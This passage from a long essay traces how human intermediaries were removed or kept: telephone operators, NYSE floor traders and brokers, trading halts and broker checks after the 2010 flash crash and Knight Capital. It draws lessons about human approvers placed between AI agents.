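State-owned postal services ran the telephones in Britain and Australia, and conversion to automatic exchanges was just as slow there. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. American regulation and private ownership therefore probably don't explain the slow pace. Monopoly still could, because neither country had a competitive telephone market either. The case shows that a firm will remove a person even without competition, but not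 whether competition would have made the removal faster.

### What happened to the operators

In a separate study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed the women who lost these jobs and the younger women who might have had them. Operators made up about 4% of young, white, American-born working women in 1920. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, so perhaps 15% of the women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

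To trace individual operators, the researchers had to link women's census records across ten years, which is difficult because most women changed their names when they married. Using family trees that amateur genealogists had built online, they linked 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. This was fewer than one in five of the operators they looked for, and they reweighted the sample to make it more representative. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, both in cities that converted and in cities that did not.

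Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators, a drop of about a third from the rate otherwise expected. Women over 25 fared worst. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Those who worked tended to be in lower-paying occupations, and few moved to another job in the telephone industry.

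To see how the next generation fared, the study compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that converted by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after conversion, which eliminated nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in those cities. Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall, because more of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Depression had hit hard.

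Meanwhile the number of operators in the telephone industry nationally rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, by which time a third of Bell telephones had dials. A growing share of calls no longer involved an operator, but anyone judging by job counts alone would have thought operators were safe. Conversion to dial left operators with long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and companies gave this harder work to older, more experienced women. Even in 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline might be nearly over, because no foreseeable machine could handle such a variety of calls. Price reports that the number of operators fell from just under 250,000 in 1960 to 40,000 by 1984.

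### Attempts to protect the operators

Operators in some cities had independent unions, but company unions replaced them in the early 1920s, just as conversion was getting under way. The early unions do not seem to have slowed it. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have converted by 1940 than otherwise similar cities, against an average of 13%. Among cities that converted, unionised ones did not clearly do so earlier, so this is not good evidence that AT&T converted to escape the unions.

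Politicians who objected to dialling often spoke as customers. In May 1930 the US Senate ordered the telephone company to remove the dial telephones from Senate offices within 30 days, complaining that senators now had to do the operators' work. Some younger senators liked dialling, and the Senate settled for telephones that could be used either by dialling or through an operator. In Britain, an MP asked the Postmaster-General in 1933 to leave the remaining manual exchanges as they were. The Postmaster-General answered that automatic service compared well with manual service and that he knew of no reason to stop converting exchanges, according to UK Parliament's *Telephone service automatic exchanges*.

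State regulators had more power, since AT&T needed their approval to change its rates. But newspapers often reported that rates went up when a city converted, to cover the cost of the equipment, which means regulators let AT&T charge customers for replacing the operators.

Job losses became a public issue in the Depression. Science News reported them in *Dial Telephones Add Almost Seventy Thousand to Jobless* (1932), and in April 1940 a congressional inquiry into economic concentration heard from AT&T executives and the operators' union. One witness, Rose Sullivan, raised the prospect that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. The Temporary National Economic Committee's summary of the hearings (1941) lists topics including displacement in the Boston area, separation pay, the union's attitude to mechanisation and "suggestions for cushioning displacement".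 These are mostly ways to make losing a job easier to bear. Conversion stopped soon afterwards, but only because the government restricted copper use during the war, and it resumed when the war ended.

No one in any of these episodes obtained a staffing rule for operators, so the case can't show whether one would have held.

### Why software may not take 90 years

Feigenbaum and Gross treat AT&T's experience as a lesson for AI, which they expect to spread slowly wherever the task it takes over is tied to many others. This seems right for a bank officer whose approval also starts the audit record and determines who is liable.

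An approval prompt in a coding tool has few such ties. Little else in the firm depends on the prompt, so β is close to zero. The long tail should also be shorter. AT&T had to pay for new equipment in every town, whereas a software company writes an automated check once and can supply it to a five-person firm for almost nothing. With F that low, removing the person saves money at firms of nearly any size, and it can take just a change of default, as in Claude Code. Firms that are only now connecting their agents to other firms' agents may not have a person to remove, because they can leave the post out from the start, whereas AT&T had spent 40 years building around its operators.

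AT&T was slow to replace its operators partly because it took time to find out whether the machine was good enough, and the same could happen with AI. From 1907 to 1917 its engineers compared the two systems almost continuously, which they could do because connection times and wrong numbers are easy to measure. A firm replacing an approver needs to know how many harmful actions the person would have stopped, and few firms measure that. Some will therefore keep the person longer than they need to, and others will remove the person before the replacement is good enough.

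## Floor traders: what happened when the rules rewarded speed

Unlike AT&T's operators, the people who traded shares by hand on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had many rivals, but for decades they also had some protection. The other American stock markets had agreed to avoid trading at a worse price than the floor was quoting, even though the floor took many seconds to answer an order. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that protected only prices a computer could trade against immediately. By late 2009 the NYSE handled a quarter of the trading in its own listed stocks, down from almost four-fifths, even though it had automated most of its business. Some floor brokers kept their jobs because one kind of late order can reach the exchange only through them.

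### What the people on the floor did

Each stock had a specialist, who stood at a fixed post on the floor and ran the market in it. The specialist announced the best available prices, matched buyers with sellers and sometimes traded with his firm's money when nobody else would. Floor brokers acted for customers outside the building. A pension fund that wanted 200,000 shares of a railway company could hire a broker to buy them in small lots through the day, because a single large order would have pushed up the price. Under the traditional system, the specialist executed every trade by hand.

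Floor trading had some advantages over anonymous trading by machine. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, explain that the same people dealt with one another every day and could build reputations. If a broker sold shares while hiding bad news about the company, the specialist could give him worse prices or less information the next time. That made it safer for everyone to quote a good price. They cite Battalio, Ellul and Jennings, who found that when the NYSE broke up these relationships by moving stocks to different parts of the floor, trading costs rose and took three months to come back down.

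The disadvantage was that people on the floor could see an outside order before deciding whether to trade with it. An investor who offered to buy at $20 had to leave the offer standing while the specialist watched which way the price was moving. Like the undertaker's wife in the story about Strowger, specialists could use their position in the middle for their own gain. They came under investigation in 2003 over their trading.

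Computers took over parts of this work gradually. In 1976 the NYSE began accepting 100-share orders electronically, though the specialist still executed them. Floor trading made up 70% of the exchange's volume in 1990–91 and about half in 1999. Its share began to fall noticeably in 2002, when the exchange let outsiders see the orders waiting in its book, and was just over 20% by June 2006.

In 2003 software also took over the specialist's task of updating the best quoted prices. Hendershott's *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* reports that this narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large stocks, so software did at least that part of the specialist's job better.

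### The rule that let buyers pass a person by

By 2005, stocks listed on the rival Nasdaq market had traded electronically for more than a decade. Networks that matched orders by computer handled a much smaller share of trading in NYSE-listed stocks, perhaps partly because of the markets' agreement about "trade-throughs". A trade-through happens when one market executes an order at a worse price than another market is displaying.

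Suppose the floor offers a stock at $20.00 and an electronic market offers it at $20.01. Under the agreement, a broker with a buying customer was meant to try the floor first and wait for an answer. By the time the specialist replied, both offers might be gone, and the customer would have to pay more than $20.01. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) calls this a serious weakness in the agreement, which dated from the era of trading floors and treated manual and automated prices alike.

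The SEC's new order protection rule, Rule 611, required markets to have procedures to prevent trade-throughs, but it protected a quotation only if it was "immediately and automatically accessible". In the example, the broker could now ignore the floor's $20.00 and buy at $20.01 at once. The SEC said the difference between automated and manual markets was often the difference between a 1-second response and a 15-second one. On 1,000 shares, a customer who skipped the floor gave up at most $10 to save about 14 seconds, which was worthwhile if the price was likely to move by more than a cent in that time.

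Regulation NMS also made manual quotations less profitable. Exchanges and other market operators sold their price data jointly, which earned them $393.7 million in 2004 after the cost of running the system. The new formula for dividing this money gave them nothing for manual quotations, which a person had to honour.

The rules did not ban specialists or order any exchange to automate. The SEC mainly wanted to strengthen price protection for long-term investors, because its staff had estimated that one trade in 40 took place at a worse price than the best on display. But the rules let others ignore a manual quotation, so an exchange that wanted others to honor its prices had to let computers trade against them. A marketplace for AI agents could put human approvers in the same position, without forbidding human approval, by adopting a technical standard that lets agents disregard any offer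 that takes more than a second to confirm.

### The Hybrid Market and the loss of market share

The NYSE introduced its Hybrid Market stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. Before then, automatic execution was available only for orders of up to 1,099 shares, and customers had to ask for it. The exchange raised the limit to a million shares and made automatic execution the default. It gave three reasons: customers wanted to choose between speed and the chance of a better price on the floor, trading volume was growing, and the SEC's rule would protect only fast markets.

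People stayed in reserve for difficult moments. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, automatic trading stopped and the specialist ran an auction. Just after the launch, automatic trading was available 98.9% of the time, which left the specialist about four minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour day. In February 2007, the exchange made these interruptions harder to trigger. Specialists could also trade through their own algorithms, under rules intended to reproduce what they had been allowed to do by hand. Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, argue that automation which preserves a market's social structure in this way may make it more resilient, and they cite the flash crash of 2010.

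The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) compares trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after these changes:

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Trades per day on all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average shares per trade | 724 | 268 |

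The NYSE lost most of its market share even though it had cut the waiting time by more than 90%. By then some exchanges answered orders in less than a thousandth of a second. In September 2009, Nasdaq and two newer electronic venues, BATS and Direct Edge, together handled 38.7% of trading in all US-listed stocks, against 14.7% for the NYSE. Another 13.2% went to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange owned by the same company as the NYSE, so that company kept some of the business its floor had lost.

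Total trading in NYSE-listed stocks almost tripled, so the NYSE's own volume fell only from about 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion. Growth in telephone calls similarly kept the number of operators rising in the 1920s while dial service spread. But the floor's share of the NYSE's volume had dropped below 10% by the middle of 2007. All markets together averaged more than 900 trades a second in 2009, too many for specialists to go back to executing each one by hand.

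The SEC fairly calls Regulation NMS an important impetus for the NYSE's automation, but the rule cannot explain the floor's whole decline. Floor trading had been shrinking since 2002, and Nasdaq stocks had gone electronic without any such rule. The old agreement probably slowed the floor's decline, and the SEC ended it when fast rivals already existed. Nobody can say how long the specialists would have lasted if the SEC had kept the agreement.

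### What investors gained and lost

The Hybrid Market gives unusually good evidence about what the people on the floor were worth, because the exchange reduced their role on known dates. Hendershott and Moulton paired each of 500 NYSE stocks with a Nasdaq stock of similar price and market value. The Nasdaq stocks did not go through the change, so comparing the two groups could separate its effects from those of other market events. The floor's share of trading in the NYSE sample fell from 15% in the month before a stock converted to 11% in the month after.

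*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) found that the change cut execution time for market orders from 10 seconds to less than one. The change also widened the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best prices available to buyers and sellers, which is what an investor pays to trade immediately. Prices became less noisy, and therefore more efficient. But a 2007 draft of the published paper had reported more short-lived volatility after the change, so the efficiency finding is less secure than the spread finding.

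They attribute the wider spreads to adverse selection. Anyone who posts a price risks trading with someone who knows more, and so asks for a wider margin to cover the likely loss. Reputation reduced some of that risk on the floor. The draft found that spreads widened even on trades entirely between people on the floor, which suggests these traders cooperated less once machines handled most of the business.

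So the floor lost its business while it was still useful. A trader who chose a fast market benefited from the speed at once, but the benefit of trust on the floor depended on enough people continuing to trade there. This fits the premise that whoever removes the person does not bear all of the loss. The loss was modest, though, and investors who cared about speed or accurate prices may well have thought the trade-off worthwhile.

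### German bond futures leave London

A trade-through agreement among American markets could not have protected a trading floor from a competitor abroad. The London International Financial Futures Exchange (LIFFE) had faced one a decade earlier, in futures on German government bonds. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Traders at LIFFE traded these contracts in a pit by shouting and using hand signals. From 1990 the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt offered almost the same contract on screens.

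London still had most of the trading at the start of 1997. Electronic trading was cheaper, but traders stayed in London for years after they could have left, because a large order is easier to fill where other traders already are. The DTB then cut its fees and made its screens available in more countries. As trading moved to Frankfurt, the remaining traders had less reason to stay in the pit, and by the end of 1998 London had almost none of the trading. LIFFE moved its own financial futures onto screens over the next two years.

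Firms bypassed the pit, which stayed open while its business went elsewhere. They could trade in Frankfurt from screens in their London offices. A British staffing rule for the pit would have bound LIFFE but not the DTB, and would probably have made switching to the DTB more attractive.

The NYSE's decline was less complete, partly because American stock markets were linked and a buyer could reach the best price on any of them. Without such links, a small shift of traffic can set off a larger one. A person's position may therefore look safe for years after a cheaper channel opens and then become worthless within months, so its past survival is a poor guide to its future.

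### The orders that only a floor broker can submit

The NYSE's floor brokers kept a more secure position in the closing auction, which sets a single final price for each stock at 4 p.m. Investment funds use that price to value their holdings. In the first nine months of 2023, the auction typically handled $17.8 billion of shares a day, according to *The shifting dynamics of the NYSE Closing Auction* (Bazinas, 2023).

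Traders generally have to submit ordinary orders for the closing auction by 3:50. After that, they can enter only orders that offset a large published imbalance between buyers and sellers. A discretionary order, or D-Order, can be on either side of the imbalance, and a broker can enter, change or cancel it until ten seconds before the auction. Closing D-Orders must go through a floor broker, so a fund manager who changes her mind at 3:55 needs one, however good her own software is.

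This is an exclusive-access rule, and both the exchange and the brokers profit from it. Hu and Murphy (2020) report in *Vestigial Tails?* that D-Order fees can be more than twice the regular closing-auction fees. They estimate that this brought the NYSE between $52 million and $101 million in extra revenue in 2018.

Customers also find it hard to go elsewhere. Another market can match buyers and sellers at 4 p.m., but the exchange that lists the stock sets the official closing price, so listing exchanges attract nearly all closing orders. Customers of the London pit had no such reason to stay. A rule that reserves a channel for certain people is much harder to bypass when the channel produces something others can't copy, such as an official price.

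### What happened when the floor closed in 2020

On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19. Electronic trading continued, so researchers could see how the market worked without the floor. Two studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) found in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* that closing the floor made trading worse. Spreads widened and pricing errors grew in the affected stocks compared with a control group. They then used two different partial reopenings to look for the cause, and concluded that people meeting in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

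Hu and Murphy examined the closing auction instead and found that it worked better without the floor. Before an auction, the exchange publishes an estimate of the price the auction will set. Because D-Orders disappeared during the closure, more of the orders were visible early. The volume matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and the estimated price at that time was about 31% closer to the final one. These changes are relative to Nasdaq, and they reversed when the floor reopened on 26 May.

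The studies differ in what they compared:

| | Brogaard and colleagues | Hu and Murphy |
|---|---|---|
| Trading studied | Trading during the day | The closing auction |
| Period | The 2020 closure and two partial reopenings | May 2011 to October 2018, and the 2020 closure |
| Comparison | Affected stocks against control stocks | NYSE against Nasdaq |
| Without the floor | Wider spreads, larger pricing errors | More accurate estimates, smaller imbalances |

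Hu and Murphy's longer sample supports their results for the closure. Before 3:55, when the NYSE adds D-Orders to its published estimate, the estimate was off by more than 1.05% on average, compared with 0.10% on Nasdaq. Final prices were also less efficient on the NYSE, where about two-thirds of the price movement in the auction reversed by the next morning, compared with one-third on Nasdaq. The version of *Vestigial Tails?* published in *Management Science* also reports that closing price changes are more likely to reverse on the NYSE.

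Both studies can be right, because a person may be useful during the day even if a privilege at the close does harm. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privilege may partly subsidise firms that have brokers on the floor and also act as designated market makers, who must continuously quote narrow spreads during the day. If so, investors in the closing auction are helping to pay for the better daytime market that Brogaard and colleagues observed.

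The NYSE's closing auction also has advantages that Hu and Murphy's measures don't capture. Jegadeesh and Wu's *Closing auctions* (2022) found that it offers more depth than Nasdaq's, so a trade of the same size moves the price less. On both exchanges, the temporary part of that price movement took three to five days to disappear.

Brogaard and colleagues' result is more relevant to whether a person between systems is worth keeping, because it is about the people themselves. However, March 2020 was an exceptional month, and information passed on in person may be worth less in a calmer one. Hu and Murphy's closure results come from removing a type of order along with the people who submit it. If the NYSE let every computer submit D-Orders until the last ten seconds, ordinary investors would still not see those orders in time, so the fault seems to lie mainly in the late, partly hidden orders.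 We can learn little from these results about the brokers' judgement.

### Software now enters the floor brokers' orders

The exclusive-access rule does not require brokers to enter D-Orders by hand, and they have stopped doing so. Lichoulas (2025) reports in *NYSE Closing Auction* that since 29 August 2025 floor brokers have used only outside firms' order-management software, which automates D-Order entry. The software already handled 69.3% of D-Orders in August 2024. Lichoulas works for the NYSE, which has an interest in presenting the change favourably, but is also well placed to know how the orders arrive.

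One benefit of automation was fewer missed orders. Bacidore, writing about an earlier version of these orders, warned that a floor trader who was slow to acknowledge one could miss the close. Automation also lets customers wait longer before sending their orders. As the software's share rose to 100%, the proportion of D-Orders that arrived in the last ten seconds before the cutoff rose from 4.45% to 13.4%.

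The broker's remaining work is mostly with customers. The NYSE describes floor brokers as agents who help institutions and other brokers find someone to take the other side of a large order. A broker can still advise a fund on how much to trade and what range of prices to accept. But the exchange also says D-Orders use technology to replicate the discretion a broker once exercised over price. Lichoulas does not mention any decision the broker must make before the software sends an order.

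A floor broker can do real work by giving advice before 3:50. But the rule only requires that an order pass through a floor broker's business. It doesn't require a person to think about the order, and a broker could hardly examine thousands of them in the final seconds. A law that allowed only licensed brokers to connect companies' AI agents could likewise produce brokers who collect a fee and run their own software.

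D-Orders remain important to the exchange. In September 2025 they made up roughly 60% of the order volume waiting for the closing auction in large NYSE-listed companies, counting orders entered from 3 p.m. onwards. The brokers' privilege is therefore no less valuable now that software enters the orders.

### Regulation NMS in late 2026

Rule 611 is still in force, but on 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind it, along with a related restriction on how markets display prices (SEC, *Regulation NMS Reforms*, 2026). The comment period ended on 17 August. In October, Gayed (2026) reported in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that a senior SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, was one of two commissioners who voted against adopting Regulation NMS in 2005.

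The full proposal, the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), argues that the rule helped make speed the main competitive advantage in trading. Because brokers could not trade through an automated price, they had to be able to reach every exchange that displayed one. That helped new exchanges survive, and these stocks now trade on 17 exchanges, up from eight in 2005. Prices on so many exchanges can briefly differ, and the fastest traders profit from the differences. The SEC does not blame the rule alone for the race for speed, and technology would have made trading faster anyway.

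Rescinding the rule would remove the legal disadvantage of a manual price, but it would not bring back the old agreement under which other markets had to wait for a manual price. The SEC bases its case for repeal on how automated and connected the markets have become. Brokers would still owe their customers the best terms reasonably available, and few would find those terms by waiting 15 seconds for an answer when other exchanges reply in a fraction of a millisecond.

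People who negotiate very large trades might gain a little. The SEC says Rule 611 can prevent two institutions from trading a large block of shares at a price outside the best displayed quotations, unless an exception applies. Without the rule, they could agree on such a price more easily, whether a person or a program arranged the deal. The proposal does not change who may submit D-Orders, so floor brokers would keep their privilege in the closing auction.

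## Trading halts, built-in delays and broker checks

By the end of the 2000s, American shares traded too quickly for a person to approve each trade. After a sudden crash in May 2010, regulators instead required every exchange to stop trading when prices moved too far, and brokers to run automated checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. In 2016 the SEC also allowed an exchange to build in a delay of less than a thousandth of a second on orders.

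### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The final official report, as Beunza and Millo summarise it, traced the fall to a program that a Kansas fund was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, because its designers took high volume to mean there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within moments, bought some of the contracts and traded heavily. That raised the volume, so the program sold even more. Then the traders reached their risk limits and withdrew.

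The futures market recovered first. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then rose, but some shares kept falling. The NYSE still interrupted automatic trading in a stock when its price moved too fast, so that people on the floor could step in. It slowed trading in the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble 24 seconds after the futures pause began, and in the consulting firm Accenture 18 seconds later. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, both stocks continued to fall as orders went to other markets.

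Regulation NMS let those markets ignore a price if a person had to carry out the trade, so a program could sell shares on any exchange where the sale would go through at once. Few real buyers remained there. In some stocks the only bids left were "stub quotes", which market makers posted at absurd prices to meet a duty to quote, with no intention of trading. Accenture traded at a penny as a result. Procter & Gamble fell to about $39 elsewhere but only to $56 on the NYSE. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at $39 instead of $56 lost $17,000 by not waiting for the floor, whereas skipping the floor cost at most $10 in the earlier example of an ordinary trade.

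Twelve days later, staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They described one view that the slowdown drove sellers to other exchanges and made the fall worse, and another that it gave buyers time to gather on the NYSE and absorb some of the selling. The staff did not choose between these views, but they listed the mismatch between exchanges as a possible cause. They also expected new rules that would pause trading in individual stocks.

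Beunza and Millo defend the NYSE's trading floor. The exchanges cancelled roughly 15,000 trades made at prices far from those before the crash, and none was made on the NYSE floor. NYSE Arca, the electronic exchange with the same owner, had to cancel some. The floor had kept dealing, since the NYSE's share of trading rose to 26% between 2:30 and 3 p.m., from 21% on earlier days. Beunza and Millo credit the brokers and market makers who gathered on the floor, saw that no news explained the fall and refused to treat the other exchanges' prices as real. The floor's market makers also had a duty to keep trading, while many high-frequency firms could stop.

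This is good evidence that the NYSE's own trades were better, but weaker evidence that human judgement was the reason. Arca had neither the slowdowns nor the people, so the comparison can't separate their effects. By Beunza and Millo's count, the NYSE slowed trading more than 70,000 times that day, compared with about 50 on a normal day. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* put the floor's workforce at about 1,500, so the people there can't have given most of those slowdowns much thought. The futures price also recovered after a pause too short for a person to do much.

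The count of cancelled trades also omits people the slowdown may have hurt. Exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, so anyone who sold Procter & Gamble at $39 bore the loss. The floor may have protected people who waited for it while making things worse for others. That would reconcile Beunza and Millo's account with the preliminary report's more critical view.

### Halts that bind every exchange

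Regulators responded with a plan to stop all the exchanges together. The SEC approved this "limit up-limit down" plan in 2012, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Software sets a band around each stock's recent average price, and no exchange may trade outside it. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops everywhere for five minutes. Such a band would have prevented anyone from selling Procter & Gamble at $39 that afternoon.

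A separate set of halts, which dates from 1988, covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all stock and stock-option trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt. Neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, but a 20% fall ends trading for the day at any hour. Before 2020 the exchanges had used market-wide halts only once. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, they used the 7% halt four times:

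| Date | Time the index had fallen 7% | Change by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The times and prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. The working group consisted of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging its members' own rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* offers more independent support. It found that prices became more volatile and spreads widened just after trading resumed, but trading volume rose and people bought more of the worst-hit stocks, so the halts seem to have helped overall.

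Fear of a halt can also make people sell before it starts. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* recounts that China introduced market-wide halts in 2016 and suspended them after four days because critics blamed them for panic selling. American exchanges decided against lowering their first threshold to 5%, partly because earlier thresholds had proved too low. Other countries still use such halts. South Korea's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 29 July 2026 after its main index fell more than 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

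These halts have survived for decades in a business where speed is valuable, probably because an exchange can't win customers by staying open while its rivals are shut. By contrast, when the NYSE alone slowed trading in 2010, its orders could go elsewhere. Halts also disrupt the industry little, because most days pass without one.

The rule works only in the markets it covers, though. Futures on the same index have a different regulator, and they hit their own overnight limit of 5% before three of the four halts in March 2020. The futures exchange later widened that limit to 7% to match the stock market. It also agreed to reopen five minutes before the stock market after a halt, so that share traders would have a price to go by.

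A fifteen-minute trading halt gives a fund manager time to look for news, telephone a client and withdraw an order. But nobody has to do any of this, and trading resumes without anyone's approval, whether or not anyone has found out what went wrong. On 16 March 2020, the halt came one second after the opening bell, before most stocks in the index had held their opening auctions.

### The market access rule

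A trading halt responds to prices, so it can come after a faulty program has already sent thousands of orders. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies earlier, at the broker that connects traders to an exchange. Brokers must maintain controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks of that access, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay*. In practice, a broker's software checks each order against limits, such as those on its size and the money the broker could lose, and blocks any order that breaks a limit.

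This is an accountability rule with an automated check attached. The broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply, but the rule doesn't require a signature on each order.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in effect for about a year when software at the broker Knight Capital malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. Knight's engineers had left an unused function in the program that routed its orders, and a change in 2005 had made that function defective. In late July 2012 they installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August certain customer orders triggered the old function. The router no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

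The SEC (2013) found that Knight's router sent over 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading, roughly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router had run.

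Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the faulty orders before the market opened. An internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that once trading began, the router kept sending orders while the technology staff looked for the fault. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate written procedures for such an incident, so its employees had little guidance on when to stop trading before looking for the cause.

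Knight's automated safeguards were just as poor. The firm had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had gone in. Its tool for monitoring financial risk could not stop orders when the firm passed its own limits. A comparison would have caught the fault almost at once, because 212 incoming orders led to about 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 for each order. An employee who had to release every order would also have noticed the repetition, but Knight could not have handled its normal business that way.

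In October 2013, in the SEC's first case under the rule, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can have added little to the firm's reasons for being careful. Knight bore most of the direct loss itself, so s in the earlier formula, the share of the loss that falls on the firm, was high, but the firm still didn't have an inexpensive check in place.

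This is a problem for accountability rules in general, because liability only makes a firm care about the failures it has thought of, and Knight had not thought of this one. The SEC says the firm's annual review mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, when the firm should have considered how the router might malfunction. An outside inspector would have learned more by deliberately feeding the router a fault.

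Knight's losses show that a firm can fail to install the checks a rule requires, and that its employees may be slow to make up for their absence. The losses aren't evidence that automated checks are worse than people at stopping runaway orders.

### Staff who can switch the software off

Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their orders in real time, with alerts that reach staff within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. This puts a human on the loop, because orders go through unless somebody stops them.

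Suppose Knight had worked under these rules, and someone had taken a minute after the alert to press the switch. At the router's average rate, about 96,000 orders would already have gone out, and Knight would have lost around $11 million. That is far less than $460 million, but a check before the orders left could have avoided that loss too.

A switch also helps only if someone is willing to use it. An employee who shuts down a broker over a false alarm will have to explain the lost business to customers and a manager, while the harm from a real fault may not be obvious for several minutes. Written authority to stop first and investigate later would make the switch more useful, as would regular drills. Without them, the employee could easily do what Knight's staff did and search for the cause while the orders continue.

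### IEX's 350 microseconds

In 2005 the SEC interpreted "immediately" in Regulation NMS as ruling out any deliberate delay in responding to orders. The trading company IEX later applied to run an exchange that delayed incoming orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. The delay gives IEX time to update prices on its system before the fastest traders can exploit outdated ones.

The SEC approved IEX in June 2016 and changed its reading of the rule. Its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) allows an intentional delay if it is too short to impair fair and efficient access to an exchange's prices. The SEC had suggested in its proposal that delays under a thousandth of a second might qualify, because distance and equipment already delay traders by that much.

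IEX's delay therefore slows software relative to other software. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light, which is 700 times as long. The SEC also said in 2005 that a quotation is not automated if anyone may use discretion over an order after it arrives, so the rule allows a protected price to have a delay, but not one in which a person makes a decision, however quickly. The SEC has proposed rescinding the rule, which would remove that legal obstacle, but an exchange with human review would still lose traders to faster rivals.

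### What the checks can't judge

These rules probably handle runaway trading better than a person in the middle would. A price band acts before anyone could read a screen, and fatigue doesn't affect it. The rules also give regulators a firm to hold responsible, as in the Knight settlement.

Catching errors is harder, because the checks cover only what they were set up to measure. A broker's software can block an order for ten million shares when the limit is one million, but it may pass an order for 50,000 shares of the wrong company, which a broker who knew the customer might have queried. A price band also works the same way in a panic as in a justified fall. In 2010 people on the floor looked for news, found none and concluded that the prices were wrong. In March 2020 there was plenty of bad news, but the fall triggered the market-wide halt just as one caused by a software fault would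 have.

The exchanges have given up that kind of judgement in most trades, which is tolerable for shares. Any two shares of a company are identical and prices are public all day, so software can easily spot a price that has gone badly wrong, and exchanges can often cancel trades made at that price.

Contracts between AI agents have fewer of these advantages. If two companies' agents agree on the wrong delivery date for a custom-made machine part, the price may look normal, and no public index will fall by 7%. A spending limit would still stop an agent from ordering a thousand parts instead of ten, and a halt could interrupt agents placing orders in a loop. But to catch the wrong date, a person or program has to check it against the date the factory needs the part.

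## Laws that require a person on the train, in the cockpit or at the petrol pump

Staffing rules can keep a person at a machine even when the employer would rather not employ one. American railways had to put firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend, airlines had to carry flight engineers, and New Jersey's petrol stations must still employ people to work the pumps. The history of these jobs is good evidence about how long a staffing rule can last when doing without the person is cheaper. It is only indirect evidence about whether a person can usefully mediate between AI systems, because these people worked beside machines rather than between them.

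Several of these rules lasted for decades. When one ended, it was usually after someone else had already managed without the person.

### The fireman on the diesel locomotive

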